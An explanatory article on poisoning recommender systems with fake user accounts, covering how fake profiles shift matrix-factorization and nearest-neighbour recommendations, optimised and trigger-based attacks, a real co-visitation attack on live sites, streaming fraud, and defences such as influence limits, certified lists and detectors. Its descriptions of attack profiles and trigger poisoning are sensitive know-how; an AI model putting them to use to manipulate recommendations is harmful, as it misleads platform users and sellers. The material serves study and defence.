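# Detecting poisoned user data in recommender systems by intervening on the model

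## How fake users change what a recommender learns

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that ranks items such as songs, videos or products for each user. It learns mostly from the profiles of many users. A profile is the record of an account's ratings, clicks, purchases or plays. Anyone who can open accounts can therefore add to the training data.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained recommender behaves as an attacker wants. Attackers usually do this with fake users, which are accounts with profiles made to influence recommendations (older papers call them shills). The target item is the one the attacker wants the recommender to show more or less often. Defenders commonly look for fake users by checking recorded profiles for odd patterns. They can also intervene by changing the training data, a test profile, the model or the live platform,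 and then measuring how the recommendations change. Few studies have applied this idea to recommenders as a whole, and whether it can work depends on what a fake profile changes inside the model.

### From a table of ratings to a ranked list

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's tastes from other people's behaviour. It can recommend a jazz record without any information about jazz, as long as people with similar histories liked the record. It starts from the user-item matrix, a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell holds that user's rating of the item or a record of a click, and nearly all the cells are empty. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses data from the review site Yelp with 504,713 ratings by 11,534 users on 25,229 items, which fill less than 0.2% of the table. *Data Poisoning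 Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) defines the recommender's task as predicting a score for every empty cell and then showing each user the unrated items with the highest predictions.

Nearest-neighbour methods are the oldest way to recommend items, and they need no trained model. As *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes them, they find the users whose histories most resemble a given user's and recommend what those users liked. A variant compares items instead of users.

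Matrix factorization does build a model. It gives each user u a short list of numbers, the vector xᵤ, and each item i a list of the same length, yᵢ. Fang and colleagues used lists of 64. To predict a score, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

score(u, i) = xᵤ · yᵢ

Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Training searches for the vectors that make this sum as small as possible:

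Σ (rᵤᵢ − xᵤ · yᵢ)² + λ (Σ ‖xᵤ‖² + Σ ‖yᵢ‖²)

The left part sums the squared errors over all known ratings rᵤᵢ. The right part penalises long vectors, which keeps the model from fitting a handful of ratings too closely, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. An item's vector thus depends on the ratings it has received and on the vectors of the users who gave them. Deep-learning recommenders like those Huang and colleagues studied keep the user and item vectors but also pass them through a neural network, which can capture relations that a plain product misses.

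### What one fake profile does to the target item

Suppose that Anna uses a nearest-neighbour system and has given high ratings to two chart hits. An attacker opens an account, rates the same two hits highly, and gives the target song five stars. The account now resembles Anna's, so the system may count it among her neighbours and recommend the target song to her. Thousands of other listeners like those hits too, so a single fake profile can resemble many of theirs.

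Suppose a matrix factorization model uses vectors with only two entries, one for a taste for chart pop and one for jazz (in a real model the entries carry no such labels). λ is 1, and the users' vectors stay fixed. The target song has one rating so far, a 1 out of 5 from a listener with the vector (0, 1). The item vector that best fits this rating is (0, 0.5). Anna, a pop fan, has the vector (2, 0), so her predicted score for the song is 0 and she will not see it.

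The fake account now gives top ratings to the hits that Anna and many others like, so training assigns it a vector close to theirs, which we can treat as (2, 0) too. It also rates the target song 5. The item vector has to fit both this rating and the old one, and the best fit becomes (2, 0.5). Anna's predicted score jumps from 0 to 4, although her profile and vector haven't changed. A jazz fan with the vector (0, 2) gets a score of 1 before and after, because the fake account shares no taste with that listener. Nine more identical fake accounts would raise Anna's score only from 4 to about 4.9.

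The same trick barely changes the predicted score of a song that many users have already rated. If 100 pop fans like Anna have all rated a song 3, her predicted score for it is 2.99, and one fake rating of 5 raises that to 3.01.

Fang and colleagues derived the general form. When a fake user with vector z raises its rating of item i slightly, the item's vector moves, for each unit of rating, by

(λI + Σ xᵤxᵤᵀ + zzᵀ)⁻¹ z

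where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the honest users who rated the item. Their derivation, like the example, treats the honest users' vectors as fixed. Multiplying the result by an honest user's vector gives the change in that user's score. Every honest rater adds a term to the matrix in brackets, and since the formula inverts that matrix, each one makes the push smaller. The direction of the push depends largely on z. An attacker therefore wants a fake profile whose vector points the same way as the vectors of many honest users, and ratings of popular items are a cheap way to get one.

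A higher score leads to a recommendation only if the target item overtakes items at the top of the user's list. Researchers therefore measure an attack's success by the hit ratio, the share of honest users whose top-N list includes the target item, where N is often 10.

### Kinds of fake profile, and how well they work

All the common designs give the target item an extreme rating and add ratings of other items, called filler items, to make the account look like a real user's. The designs differ in how they choose and rate the filler. A random profile gives arbitrary items arbitrary scores. An average profile rates each filler item near that item's mean, so the attacker has to know or guess the means. A bandwagon profile gives high ratings to very popular items, as in Anna's case. None of these designs depends on how the recommender works, which often limits their effect, according to Huang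 and colleagues. They also follow fixed patterns that defenders can learn to detect. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) write in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* that this pushed attackers towards optimised profiles.

To create an optimised profile, an attacker searches for the fake data that will best serve their aim once the recommender has trained on it. The attacker has to train a recommender on each candidate, or approximate that training, to find out its effect. Attackers who cannot see the real system train a substitute and optimise against that.

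The attack of Fang and colleagues works on matrix factorization and builds one fake user at a time. For each fake user, it uses the formula above to choose up to 20 filler items that do the most to lift the target item past those now in honest users' top tens. It then draws each filler item's rating from around that item's average, so that the profile looks honest. To decide which honest users to aim at, the attack estimates how much the target item's predicted scores would shift if a given user's ratings were removed. A defender can make the same estimate for a suspected fake user.

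The table gives the hit ratios they measured for top-ten lists, averaged over ten target items that they picked at random.

| Fake users, as a share of honest users | Amazon Digital Music | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0017 | 0.0015 |
| 0.3% | 0.0543 | 0.0643 |
| 0.5% | 0.1521 | 0.2262 |
| 1% | 0.2567 | 0.4415 |
| 3% | 0.4172 | 0.5429 |
| 5% | 0.6021 | 0.6813 |

On Yelp, half a percent is about 58 fake accounts. They put a randomly chosen business into the top ten of more than a fifth of honest users, up from about one in 700. The attacker is a strong one who knows all the ratings, the algorithm and its settings. But much of the damage comes simply from having accounts that praise an obscure item, and optimising the attack adds less than one might expect. With the same number of accounts on Yelp, an older attack that filled its profiles with random items reached 16.23% of honest users.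 At the 5% level, it reached 64.42%, compared with 68.13% for the optimised attack.

Results on other kinds of recommender are more mixed. Huang and colleagues attacked a deep-learning recommender with 5% fake users and reported that unpopular target items on the Last.fm music dataset reached about 52.6 times as many honest users as before, though a large multiple can be a small absolute effect when the starting point is close to zero. On the larger MovieLens-1M set of film ratings, random target items reached only about one honest user in a hundred (a hit ratio of 0.0099).

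*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested fake histories on generative recommenders, a newer design that produces the next item's code piece by piece, as a language model produces text. Fake histories made up 1% of the training histories. When they consisted of random items followed by the target, the target's top-ten hit rate on a dataset of industrial products rose by only 0.1 percentage points. It rose by 43.3 points when the fake histories placed a particular popular item, the trigger, just before the target. Both increases were measured on test histories ending in the trigger, so they don't show the effect on users in general. The difference suggests that in these systems the order of items in a fake history can matter more than the number of times the target appears.

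Most of this work is about promoting an item. The same methods can demote one, such as a competitor's product. Huang and colleagues point out that because a recommendation list has a fixed number of places, an attacker can push an item out by promoting others. Some attackers have no target item and want to make everybody's recommendations worse. Wang and colleagues attribute these untargeted attacks mainly to rivals of the platform, and targeted ones to individual sellers. A defender who looks only for one suspiciously successful item will miss an attack that only lowers overall quality.

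### What poisoning by fake users is not

An attacker can also tamper with the history of one real person. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method in which a malicious web page makes the victim's browser send requests to a site where the victim is logged in, so the site records visits or clicks that the victim never intended. This changes the recommendations for that person only, and the method is hard to use on a large scale because it requires a security hole. Their survey distinguishes poisoning from attacks made at the moment of recommendation, which temporarily alter an input but leave the trained model unchanged. Poisoning changes the model itself, so it also changes the recommendations of people whose accounts the attacker never touched.

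Some newer recommenders use a large language model to read item titles and descriptions. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui et al., 2026) treats small malicious edits to this text as a separate class of attack, to which these recommenders are especially vulnerable. A seller can carry out such an attack from a single genuine account by rewriting a product description, so removing users from the training data would not undo it.

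Even without an attacker, a recommender's feedback loop can make an item with little history climb suddenly, which can look just like a promotion attack. The recommender shows an item, people click on it because it is in front of them, the clicks enter the training data, and the item rises further. Accidental clicks and clickbait distort the data similarly. An item's rise is therefore weak evidence of poisoning unless something also links the rise to accounts that exist to promote the item.

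### Evidence from live platforms

The most direct test on real sites dates from 2017, when Yang and Gong presented *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* at a security conference. They attacked "People who viewed this also viewed" lists. To build these lists, a system counts how often people visit two items together and divides by a function of the items' popularity. In the version that YouTube published, the divisor is the product of the two visit counts, which favours obscure items. The given video's own count is the same for every candidate, so it can be left out when comparing them. A rival with 20,000 views and 100 co-visits then gets a ratio of 0.005, while a target with 400 views, 200 of them fake co-visits, gets 0.5. YouTube used a threshold to exclude the least popular items.

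Yang and Gong ran a script on one computer for three weeks to promote 20 items and demote 20 on each of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. The script faked co-visits by opening pairs of pages one after the other. On YouTube it made about 2,400 fake co-visits every twelve hours, and the recommendation lists began to change after a day or two. The lists changed as intended for more than half of the targeted videos. On average, each promoted video appeared beside more than 200 others, with over 600,000 views combined. That total counts views of the surrounding videos, so it does not measure how many people saw the promoted one.

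The attack had smaller effects on other sites. On Yelp, a target restaurant appeared in the recommendation lists of somewhat more than 20 others, but the attack could not displace a few entries, perhaps because sponsors had paid for them. eBay gave far more weight to registered users than to anonymous visitors, so the researchers opened ten accounts by hand. They also avoided very popular videos and reported the weakness to the companies. These results do not show that the same attack would work on those sites today.

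Recent documented cases involve music and are more about money than recommendations. On 6 October 2026 a federal judge in New York sentenced Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, to 18 months in prison. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) calls it the first federal criminal case of its kind. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), dates the scheme from about 2017 to 2024 and lists Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music among the platforms. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that Smith ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time. The accounts played hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times and earned him about $8.1 million in royalties. According to prosecutors, cited in NDTV Profit's *The $8 Million Beat*,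 Smith's catalogue had 80.9 million streams on YouTube Music family plans in April 2023, compared with 9.3 million for all of Taylor Swift's songs.

The case proves that one person can keep thousands of fake accounts running on major platforms for years, but not that the accounts changed anyone's recommendations, and WFAE reports no such effect. Smith had a reason to avoid one, since a sudden hit would have attracted attention, and he spread the plays thinly over his catalogue. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, now that AI makes songs cheap to produce, the general pattern is millions of tracks with a few thousand plays each. Accounts that play only such tracks share little with honest listeners, so under matrix factorization they should have little influence on those listeners' recommendations. The same accounts could have more influence if they also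 played popular music.

The best public figures on the scale of streaming fraud come from the French service Deezer. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that Deezer judged 8% of all its streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, and up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks. AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, so if the figures cover the same period, at least about two-thirds of the fraudulent streams went to other music. Deezer also removes the AI-generated tracks it detects from its algorithmic recommendations, according to SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI generated*, and pays no royalties on streams it considers fraudulent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). All these figures are Deezer's own, and its fraud figures include only the fraud it recognised.

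Platforms disclose little about how their recommenders work. Yang and Gong could not find out how eBay's and Amazon's recommenders worked, so they inferred the method from the wording on the page. Before running their experiments, they spent about a week estimating quantities that the sites kept private. Wang and colleagues' 2024 survey likewise describes real recommenders as black boxes whose training data and algorithms attackers can rarely see. This secrecy makes optimised attacks harder to build. It also means that outside researchers measure hit ratios on public datasets with recommenders they have trained themselves, while the companies keep the records that could show how often fake users change what honest users see.

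## What robustness to manipulation means and what it costs

A platform can limit the harm that fake users do without identifying them. A recommender is robust to manipulation if an attacker with a given number of fake users can change its output only by a limited amount, whatever those users rate. Researchers have measured this change by the average shift in predicted ratings, the net harm to one person, the total benefit to all honest users, and the number of items on a list that survive an attack. A system can do well on any of these measures and still let an attacker place one item in front of many people.

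### Robustness, accuracy and detection

Robustness alone is easy to achieve. Resnick and Sami point out in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* that a recommender that discards every rating and recommends arbitrary items is perfectly secure. It is also useless, so a claim of robustness means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

Robustness to manipulation is different from stability under random noise. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish resistance to deliberate attack from tolerance of noisy data and from the ability to cope with data unlike the training data. Accidental clicks are spread across many items and partly cancel out, while fake users all push in the same direction, so a recommender that barely changes after ten thousand stray clicks could still change a lot after a few hundred coordinated ones.

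Robustness also differs from detection. A detector lists suspected fake users, and removing them helps only to the extent that the list is correct. In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a cat-and-mouse game in which attackers reshape their profiles to get past each new defence. Attackers can also adapt to a recommender trained against simulated attacks. A proof of robustness covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks not yet invented, but it doesn't identify fake users.

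### Why nearest-neighbour systems are easy to manipulate

*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) measures robustness by comparing two copies of the same recommender. One copy learns only from honest profiles, and the other also learns from manipulated ones. Both then predict an honest user's ratings one at a time, using the ratings the user has given so far. The distortion is the typical difference between the two copies' predictions over the first n products the user rates.

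They proved a limit on this distortion for a class of recommenders that they call linear. A linear recommender learns how probable each possible set of tastes is. What it learns from two batches of data together is the weighted average of what it would learn from each batch alone. If a share r of the profiles is manipulated, then

P(combined) = (1 − r) · P(honest) + r · P(manipulated)

The recommender does not know which profiles belong to which batch, but each new rating from a user is evidence about which part of the mixture describes that user better. Suppose half the profiles are manipulated, and the honest part of the model gives each of Anna's ratings a probability of 0.8, while the manipulated part gives each a probability of 0.4. Each rating doubles the odds in favour of the honest part. After five ratings the odds are 32 to 1, and the manipulated data have only 3% of the weight in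 the next prediction.

The general limit follows from the same formula. The combined model gives any series of ratings at least (1 − r) times the probability that the honest model gives it. One can measure the gap between the two models' predictions by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Over all of a user's ratings, the expected gap then adds up to no more than ln(1/(1 − r)). The average gap per rating is therefore at most

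(1/n) · ln(1/(1 − r))

For ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, this means that the root-mean-square difference between the two copies' predictions is at most

√( (1/2n) · ln(1/(1 − r)) )

The limit holds even if the attackers work together and know the algorithm and every honest rating. With 10% of the data manipulated, the distortion is below 0.05 once a user has rated 22 products. Yan and Van Roy use the limit to work out how many ratings a system should collect from each new user before it recommends anything. A system that predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time without manipulation can stay at 75% by collecting 21 ratings. If half the data were manipulated, the same formula would give about 139 ratings.

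Nearest-neighbour systems have no such limit in general. According to Yan and Van Roy, Amazon, Netflix and YouTube all used them at the time. Yan and Van Roy constructed a case in which a longer history does not help. All honest users like the odd-numbered films and dislike the even-numbered ones. The films come in pairs, and each honest profile rates some pairs and leaves the others blank. For every honest profile, the attacker adds a copy that rates the blank films the opposite way from how honest users would.

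A new user with honest tastes now rates the films in order. To predict the user's rating of the next odd-numbered film, the system looks for profiles that have rated it and that agree best with the user so far. It finds equal numbers of honest profiles, faithful copies of those profiles, and copies that fill in a rating for this film where the original had none. The filled-in ratings are wrong, so the system predicts 2/3 where it should predict 1. The same error recurs at every odd-numbered film because each new rating rules out honest and manipulated neighbours in equal numbers. The distortion therefore stays at 1/(3√2), or about 0.24, however many films the user rates. For a linear recommender with the same share of manipulated data, the limit on distortion is below 0.24 after seven ratings.

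The example uses one very simple nearest-neighbour rule, and Yan and Van Roy don't claim that every variant would fail on it. They also tested a more common version on real data. They took ratings of 500 films from Netflix's published data, using 4,000 users as honest training data and 1,000 as test users. They then added fake profiles until these made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training profiles. Each fake profile gave top ratings to the same 250 films and copied the usual spread of ratings for the rest.

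On these data, the distortion of a linear method called kernel density estimation stayed below the theoretical limit, while that of the nearest-neighbour method went far above it. The distortion of a naive Bayes method, which sorts users into types, also stayed below the limit. Yan and Van Roy call this method asymptotically linear, meaning that it approaches the weighted average as the data grow. The proof for asymptotically linear methods is weaker because it assumes that honest and manipulated profiles are random draws from fixed distributions, and an attacker who tailors each profile can violate that assumption.

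Robustness did not reduce accuracy in this experiment. For users with long histories and without any attack, naive Bayes made the smallest errors and the nearest-neighbour method made the largest. None of the methods was competitive with the accuracy Netflix reported for its own system, but Yan and Van Roy had not tuned them for that. The exact limit does not apply to matrix factorization, which fits a single set of vectors to all the ratings at once. However, Yan and Van Roy note that some methods based on principal component analysis, which is closely related to matrix factorization, are asymptotically linear under certain assumptions about the data.

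The main gap in the guarantee is that it covers only an average over products, so it may not protect a single product that an attacker targets. With 10% manipulated data, the formula would allow one prediction to be wrong by about 0.23 if the others were unaffected, and a longer history would not reduce that figure. Yan and Van Roy considered measuring the worst distortion of any product but decided against it because the system does not know how many manipulators there are or what they want. They say that their algorithms guarantee nothing for an individual product.

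### Earning influence with accurate ratings

Resnick and Sami start from the raters. Their 2008 letter describes the Influence Limiter, an algorithm that gives every new account very little influence and lets it earn more by being useful. The algorithm works for one target user at a time, or for a group whose members all get the same recommendations. (This "target user" is the person who receives the recommendations, and has nothing to do with the attacker's target item.)

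Each time a rater rates an item, the system records how far that rating moved the prediction for the target user. If the target user later rates the item, the system can calculate whether the rater's rating made the prediction better or worse, and it raises or lowers the rater's allowance accordingly. The system then weakens the rater's next rating so that, even if it is as misleading as possible, the harm cannot exceed the allowance.

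A recommender is (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake identities cannot cause more than c of immediate damage, measured as the increase in prediction error summed over all items. Every account starts with an allowance of c/n, which is the damage it may do before it has proved useful. With n = 1,000 and c = 10, the allowance is 0.01, and a thousand fake accounts that all use their full allowance do 10 of damage in total. If the error on one item can be at most 1, that is as bad as ten completely wrong predictions for the target user.

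In this invented example, Anna is the target user and Ben is a new rater with an allowance of 0.01. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and Anna's rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The system predicts 0.5 for a song, and Ben's rating would raise that to 0.8. If Anna then rated the song 0, Ben would have increased the error from 0.25 to 0.64, far more than his allowance permits, so the system raises the prediction only to about 0.51. Anna actually rates the song 1. Ben's rating has therefore reduced the error by about 0.01, and his allowance rises to about 0.02. If he is right about the next song as well, it almost doubles again. After six songs like this, his allowance exceeds 0.39, the most harm such a rating can do, and his next such rating counts in full.

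If Ben is a fake user, he can earn influence the same way and then use it to mislead Anna. He can do a lot of harm with one rating, but by then he has done almost as much good, and the net damage never exceeds his initial 0.01. Misreporting his opinions along the way doesn't help him, because accurate ratings earn influence fastest. An honest rater with a good record also gains a lot of influence, so high influence doesn't prove manipulation. The guarantee requires no payments between users and makes no assumption about what share of raters is honest.

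Resnick and Sami limit the net damage across all items rather than the damage to each one, because a fixed cap per item would discard more of the information good raters provide. An attacker who wants to promote a single song may therefore recommend other songs honestly for a while. The platform gains some good recommendations, but the target song is still promoted.

### The price per honest rater

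The drawback of the Influence Limiter is that it discards information from genuine raters. For example, it ignored most of the information in Ben's first few ratings, even though they were accurate. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information discarded from each genuine rater, across all the items that person rates, is at most on the order of log(n/c).

The logarithm arises because the allowance starts at c/n and doubles with every accurate rating, so it takes about log₂(n/c) doublings to reach 1. In the example, n/c is 100, which takes about seven doublings. Withstanding a million fake identities instead of a thousand, with the same limit of 10 on the damage, would raise n/c to 100,000 and require only about ten more doublings.

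They also proved that, in the worst case, any (n, c)-robust recommender must discard information on the order of log(n/c) from each genuine rater. Together, the two results show that a better algorithm could reduce this worst-case loss by at most a constant factor.

The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Suppose a thousand fake accounts guess whether Anna will like each of ten songs. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so about one of them will have a perfect record by luck. A system that must withstand a thousand fake accounts therefore can't treat ten correct ratings as proof of good judgement, and it has to limit the influence of honest raters with the same record.

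The more fake accounts an attacker creates, the longer the good record that one of them can build by luck. With unlimited accounts, some will match any record an honest rater could have. To stay robust, the system would then have to discard all information from genuine raters. Resnick and Sami conclude that no useful recommender can be robust against an unlimited number of fake identities.

Platforms can respond by limiting how many accounts an attacker can create. Yan and Van Roy discuss asking for a credit card number, which would intrude on privacy and drive people away from a free service such as YouTube. They also mention using only purchases, which are harder to fake than page views but much less plentiful. *Dependable Filtering* instead lets attackers create as many accounts as they like, but limits an attack by the number of honest users the attacker has fooled into explicitly trusting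 a fake account. This requires a social network in which people state whom they trust, which many recommenders lack.

The Influence Limiter's guarantee also covers only immediate damage. It counts how much a rating changes the prediction when it arrives and leaves out later effects, which can be large in collaborative filtering. A fake user's ratings of popular songs may be perfectly accurate and still change how later ratings affect the recommender's predictions. Resnick and Sami consider this threat more acute in recommenders than in the prediction markets that inspired their method, because the algorithms are well known and an attacker can work out the later effects in advance. The scoring also depends on the target user eventually rating the item, and people don't rate a random selection of what they see. Resnick and Sami list correcting for this bias as an open problem.

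### Sharing evidence among people who rarely meet

The Influence Limiter works best when the same raters advise the same person many times, but on a big platform most pairs of users have few items in common. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014; published at COLT 2016) presents a protocol for this situation.

Each round begins with a proposal, for example that a certain user watch a certain film. The protocol gives the probability with which the user should go ahead. If the user does, they report a payoff between −ρ and ρ, where a positive number means the film was worth watching. All the probabilities start at 1, which amounts to trusting everyone. After each round, a learning algorithm makes small changes to the probabilities, raising them for some pairs and lowering them for others. In the more general version, two users decide whether to do each other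 favours.

Christiano compares the result with an ideal in which the honest users knew from the start which items were good for them and tried only those. With N participants, counting both users and items, and T rounds, the honest users' total payoff falls short of the ideal by at most an amount of the order of

ρ · (N · T²)^(1/3)

If k = T/N is the average number of rounds per participant, each additional dishonest user adds at most about ρ · k^(2/3) to the honest users' combined loss. Leaving aside a constant factor, that is 100ρ when k is 1,000 and 10,000ρ when k is a million, so the loss divided by k falls from 0.1ρ to 0.01ρ. For a given k, the bound does not depend on the size of the community. Christiano also proved that, under any protocol, the loss per dishonest user is at least on the order of ρ · k^(1/2) in some cases, because the honest users need that much bad experience to tell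 who is dishonest.

The guarantee applies to every group of honest users at once. For example, it protects both jazz fans and pop fans, even though their tastes may differ and the protocol does not identify either group. The Influence Limiter gives a tighter limit for each fake identity, which can do at most c/n net damage to a target user however many items it rates. Christiano accepts a weaker limit so that the method works when users rarely get advice from the same source twice. In both systems, the possible damage grows with the number of fake accounts.

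The protocol has serious gaps as a recommender. It only filters proposals, so something else has to generate them, and it cannot pick the best of several hundred sellers of the same product. Users also have to report payoffs relative to what they would have done otherwise, so a good film should get a negative number if Anna would have watched a great one instead.

The algorithm also needs a lot of computation, because after every round it solves an optimisation problem over a matrix with 3N rows and 3N columns. For the Yelp data that Fang and colleagues attacked, this matrix would have about 12 billion entries. Christiano suggests that an algorithm based on random walks that needs less computation might one day replace this step.

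### Certifying a list by majority vote

Most users see a short list of recommendations, and PORE, the system that Jia and colleagues built, gives a guarantee about the list itself. They call a recommender (e, r)-provably robust for a user if at least r of the N items that the user would see without an attack stay on the list when an attacker adds up to e fake users. The attacker may know everything about the system, and each fake user may give any rating to any number of items.

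PORE can use any ordinary recommender as its base. It trains the base recommender only on the profiles of s randomly sampled users, then uses it to recommend one item to each of them. It repeats this many times with new samples. Each user's final list consists of the N items recommended to them most often.

A sample with no fake users yields the same nominations as it would have without the attack. For a sample with even one fake user, PORE assumes the worst case, in which the attacker decides the nomination. The guarantee is therefore stronger when more samples contain no fake users. The smallest dataset that Jia and colleagues used, MovieLens-100k, has 943 users and 1,682 films, and their standard setting drew 200 users per sample. Of the samples that include Anna, 79% contain no fake users if the attacker adds one, and 31% if the attacker adds five.

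To leave fewer than r of Anna's original items on a list of ten, the attacker has to lift 11 − r other items above one of them, and must divide the captured nominations among those items. This protects the strongest items. But the clean nominations have to be shared out too, among the r items that are to survive. Write q for the share of Anna's samples that are clean. Even in the best case, where the clean nominations go to those r items in equal parts and to nothing else, the guarantee requires

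q / r > (1 − q) / (11 − r)

which simplifies to r < 11q. The table gives the resulting ceilings for the standard setting on MovieLens-100k. They follow from the voting rule by arithmetic, and an actual certificate may be lower.

| Fake users | Anna's samples without a fake user | Most places out of ten that a certificate can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 8 |
| 2 | 62% | 6 |
| 5 | 31% | 3 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1 |
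| 11 | 7.5% | 0 |

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate may fall to zero when a large share of the users, such as 49%, is fake. But at this setting it must reach zero at 11 fake accounts, or about 1.2% of the honest users. Smaller samples would let the certificate cover more fake accounts because each sample is more likely to contain none, but a recommender trained on fewer users has less data to learn from.

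PORE cannot train a model on every possible sample, so Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 models and estimated the nomination rates from those. Their statistical method keeps the chance that any user's certificate is wrong below 0.1%. The researchers chose to protect films that each user had rated but that were withheld from the training data. The certificate then guarantees a minimum precision, which is the share of a user's list made up of these films.

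In these tests, larger samples gave a higher guarantee against a few fake users, but the guarantee fell faster as more fake users were added. PORE did clearly better than an earlier voting method for classifiers, which assign each input a single label. On a dataset of ten million ratings, a single fake user eliminated the earlier method's guarantee but not PORE's. The improvement comes from considering several competing items together, since the attacker has to split the captured nominations among them.

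PORE loses little accuracy when there is no attack. With an item-based recommender as its base, precision for lists of ten went from 0.331 to 0.333 on MovieLens-100k and from 0.270 to 0.263 on the larger MovieLens-1M. With a different base recommender, precision on MovieLens-1M rose from 0.324 to 0.363. The main drawback is the computing needed to train PORE's models. A fairly small number of models is enough for good recommendations, but tight certificates need many more. For the ten-million-rating dataset, Jia and colleagues reduced the number to 1,000 because each model took longer to train.

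The certificate also requires clean starting data. A platform that already has fake users can use PORE to limit the effect of additional ones, but the existing fake users may have influenced the recommendation list it certifies.

### What the certificates leave open

PORE covers untargeted attacks, which try to make recommendations worse in general. Suppose it certifies nine of the ten places on every user's list. An attacker could still put the target item in the tenth place on all of them, for a hit ratio of 100%, without violating the guarantee. On MovieLens-100k at the standard setting, a single fake user already leaves at least two places uncovered. Jia and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Defenders would need an upper limit on how many honest users' lists a given number of fake users can add the target item to.

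This gap is large because promotion is often the more serious threat. *Spattack* (2025) describes targeted attacks as typically more harmful in practice than untargeted ones because they may go unnoticed. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports an attack on public datasets that made target items more visible using fake profiles amounting to as little as 0.05% of users.

PORE allows a fake user to rate every film in the catalogue. On MovieLens-100k, one such account would add 1.7% to the total number of ratings, and Jia and colleagues note that a platform could easily spot it. The later *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) therefore made a tighter assumption, that each fake user can rate at most ten items, when it compared its certificates with PORE's on the same dataset. This limit leaves the attacker fewer options and should allow stronger guarantees, but they hold only if the platform enforces it.

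Newer certificates cover other kinds of attack. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) also trains on randomly chosen parts of the data, and adds further randomness to reduce the effect of the corrupted examples. Its results are for classifiers and don't carry over directly to recommenders, where a user has many right answers instead of one.

*Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) studies recommenders in which a seller manipulates the title and cover of a new item. In its main experiment, the attacked items' reach grew from 1.6% to 12.8% without the defence and from 3.3% to 5.0% with it. The quality of the overall ranking stayed within 4% of the undefended system's, partly because the defence applies only to new items, while items with an established history keep their usual ranking method. The defence's guarantee does not cover fake users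 who rate those established items.

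## Finding fake users by inspecting their data

Detectors that work by inspection examine the recorded data and change nothing. Two figures describe their performance: the detection rate, which is the share of fake users they flag, and the false positive rate, which is the share of honest users they flag.

### Unusual profiles

The simplest detectors reduce each profile to a few statistics. In *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, Feng, Yang and colleagues begin with five: the number of items a user has rated, the user's average rating, the user's average ratings for very popular and for very unpopular items, and the distance between the user's ratings and the usual ratings of the same items. A fake profile with arbitrary scores stands out on the last statistic because its ratings are far from the usual ones for nearly every item. An older detector, DegreeSAD, uses the popularity of the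 items in a profile.

To identify fake users from such statistics, researchers often train a classifier on examples of honest and fake users. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, trained one on features of users' ratings. It wrongly flagged a small fraction of the honest users and missed 20% to 50% of the fake ones. The attacks still worked after the researchers removed every flagged account.

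If an attacker's accounts amount to 1% of honest users and a detector catches 70% of them, the remaining accounts amount to 0.3% of honest users. In the 2020 matrix factorization experiments described earlier, that many fake users put the target item in the top ten of 6.4% of honest users on Yelp data, compared with 0.15% without an attack. This is only a rough guide to what missed accounts can do, because the recommender and the attack were different.

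### Profiles that resemble each other

When an attacker makes many profiles from one recipe, their resemblance to each other is another sign that they are fake. A common measure of resemblance is cosine similarity. When the data record only which items each user has rated, it equals the number of items both users rated divided by the square root of the product of their profile lengths. For example, two fake users who each rated 40 items and have 30 in common have a similarity of 0.75, while two honest users who each rated 40 items and have six in common have a similarity of 0.15.

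Comparing raw profiles is unreliable when nearly all the cells are empty. Many detectors therefore start with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which users differ most and describes each user by a position along them. In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested an early method of this type, PCA-VarSelect, on film ratings. It caught 53% of the fake users with random profiles and 75% of those with bandwagon profiles, which give popular items high ratings. On four newer attacks it did worse than picking accounts at random, catching none of the fakes while flagging about 17% of the honest users each time.

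Graph methods look for whole groups of fake accounts by building a network of accounts, or of accounts and items, and searching it for suspicious patterns. Feng and colleagues link two users if they have rated at least ten of the same items, so accounts that follow a common plan form a dense cluster. CBS starts from suspicious accounts and spreads the suspicion through the network, while GAGE converts each account's position in the network into a vector and groups similar vectors. However, honest fans of the same blockbusters also form clusters, which can make fake groups hard to distinguish.

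STOP, a detector built by Feng and colleagues, tries to remove these accidental links. It sets aside users with little connection to the rest, estimates which of the remaining links are meaningful, and separates long-lasting links from short-lived ones, since coordinated accounts may act together only briefly. It then places every user in a space with two spheres around a common centre. STOP flags users outside the larger sphere as unusual and users inside the smaller one as suspiciously average.

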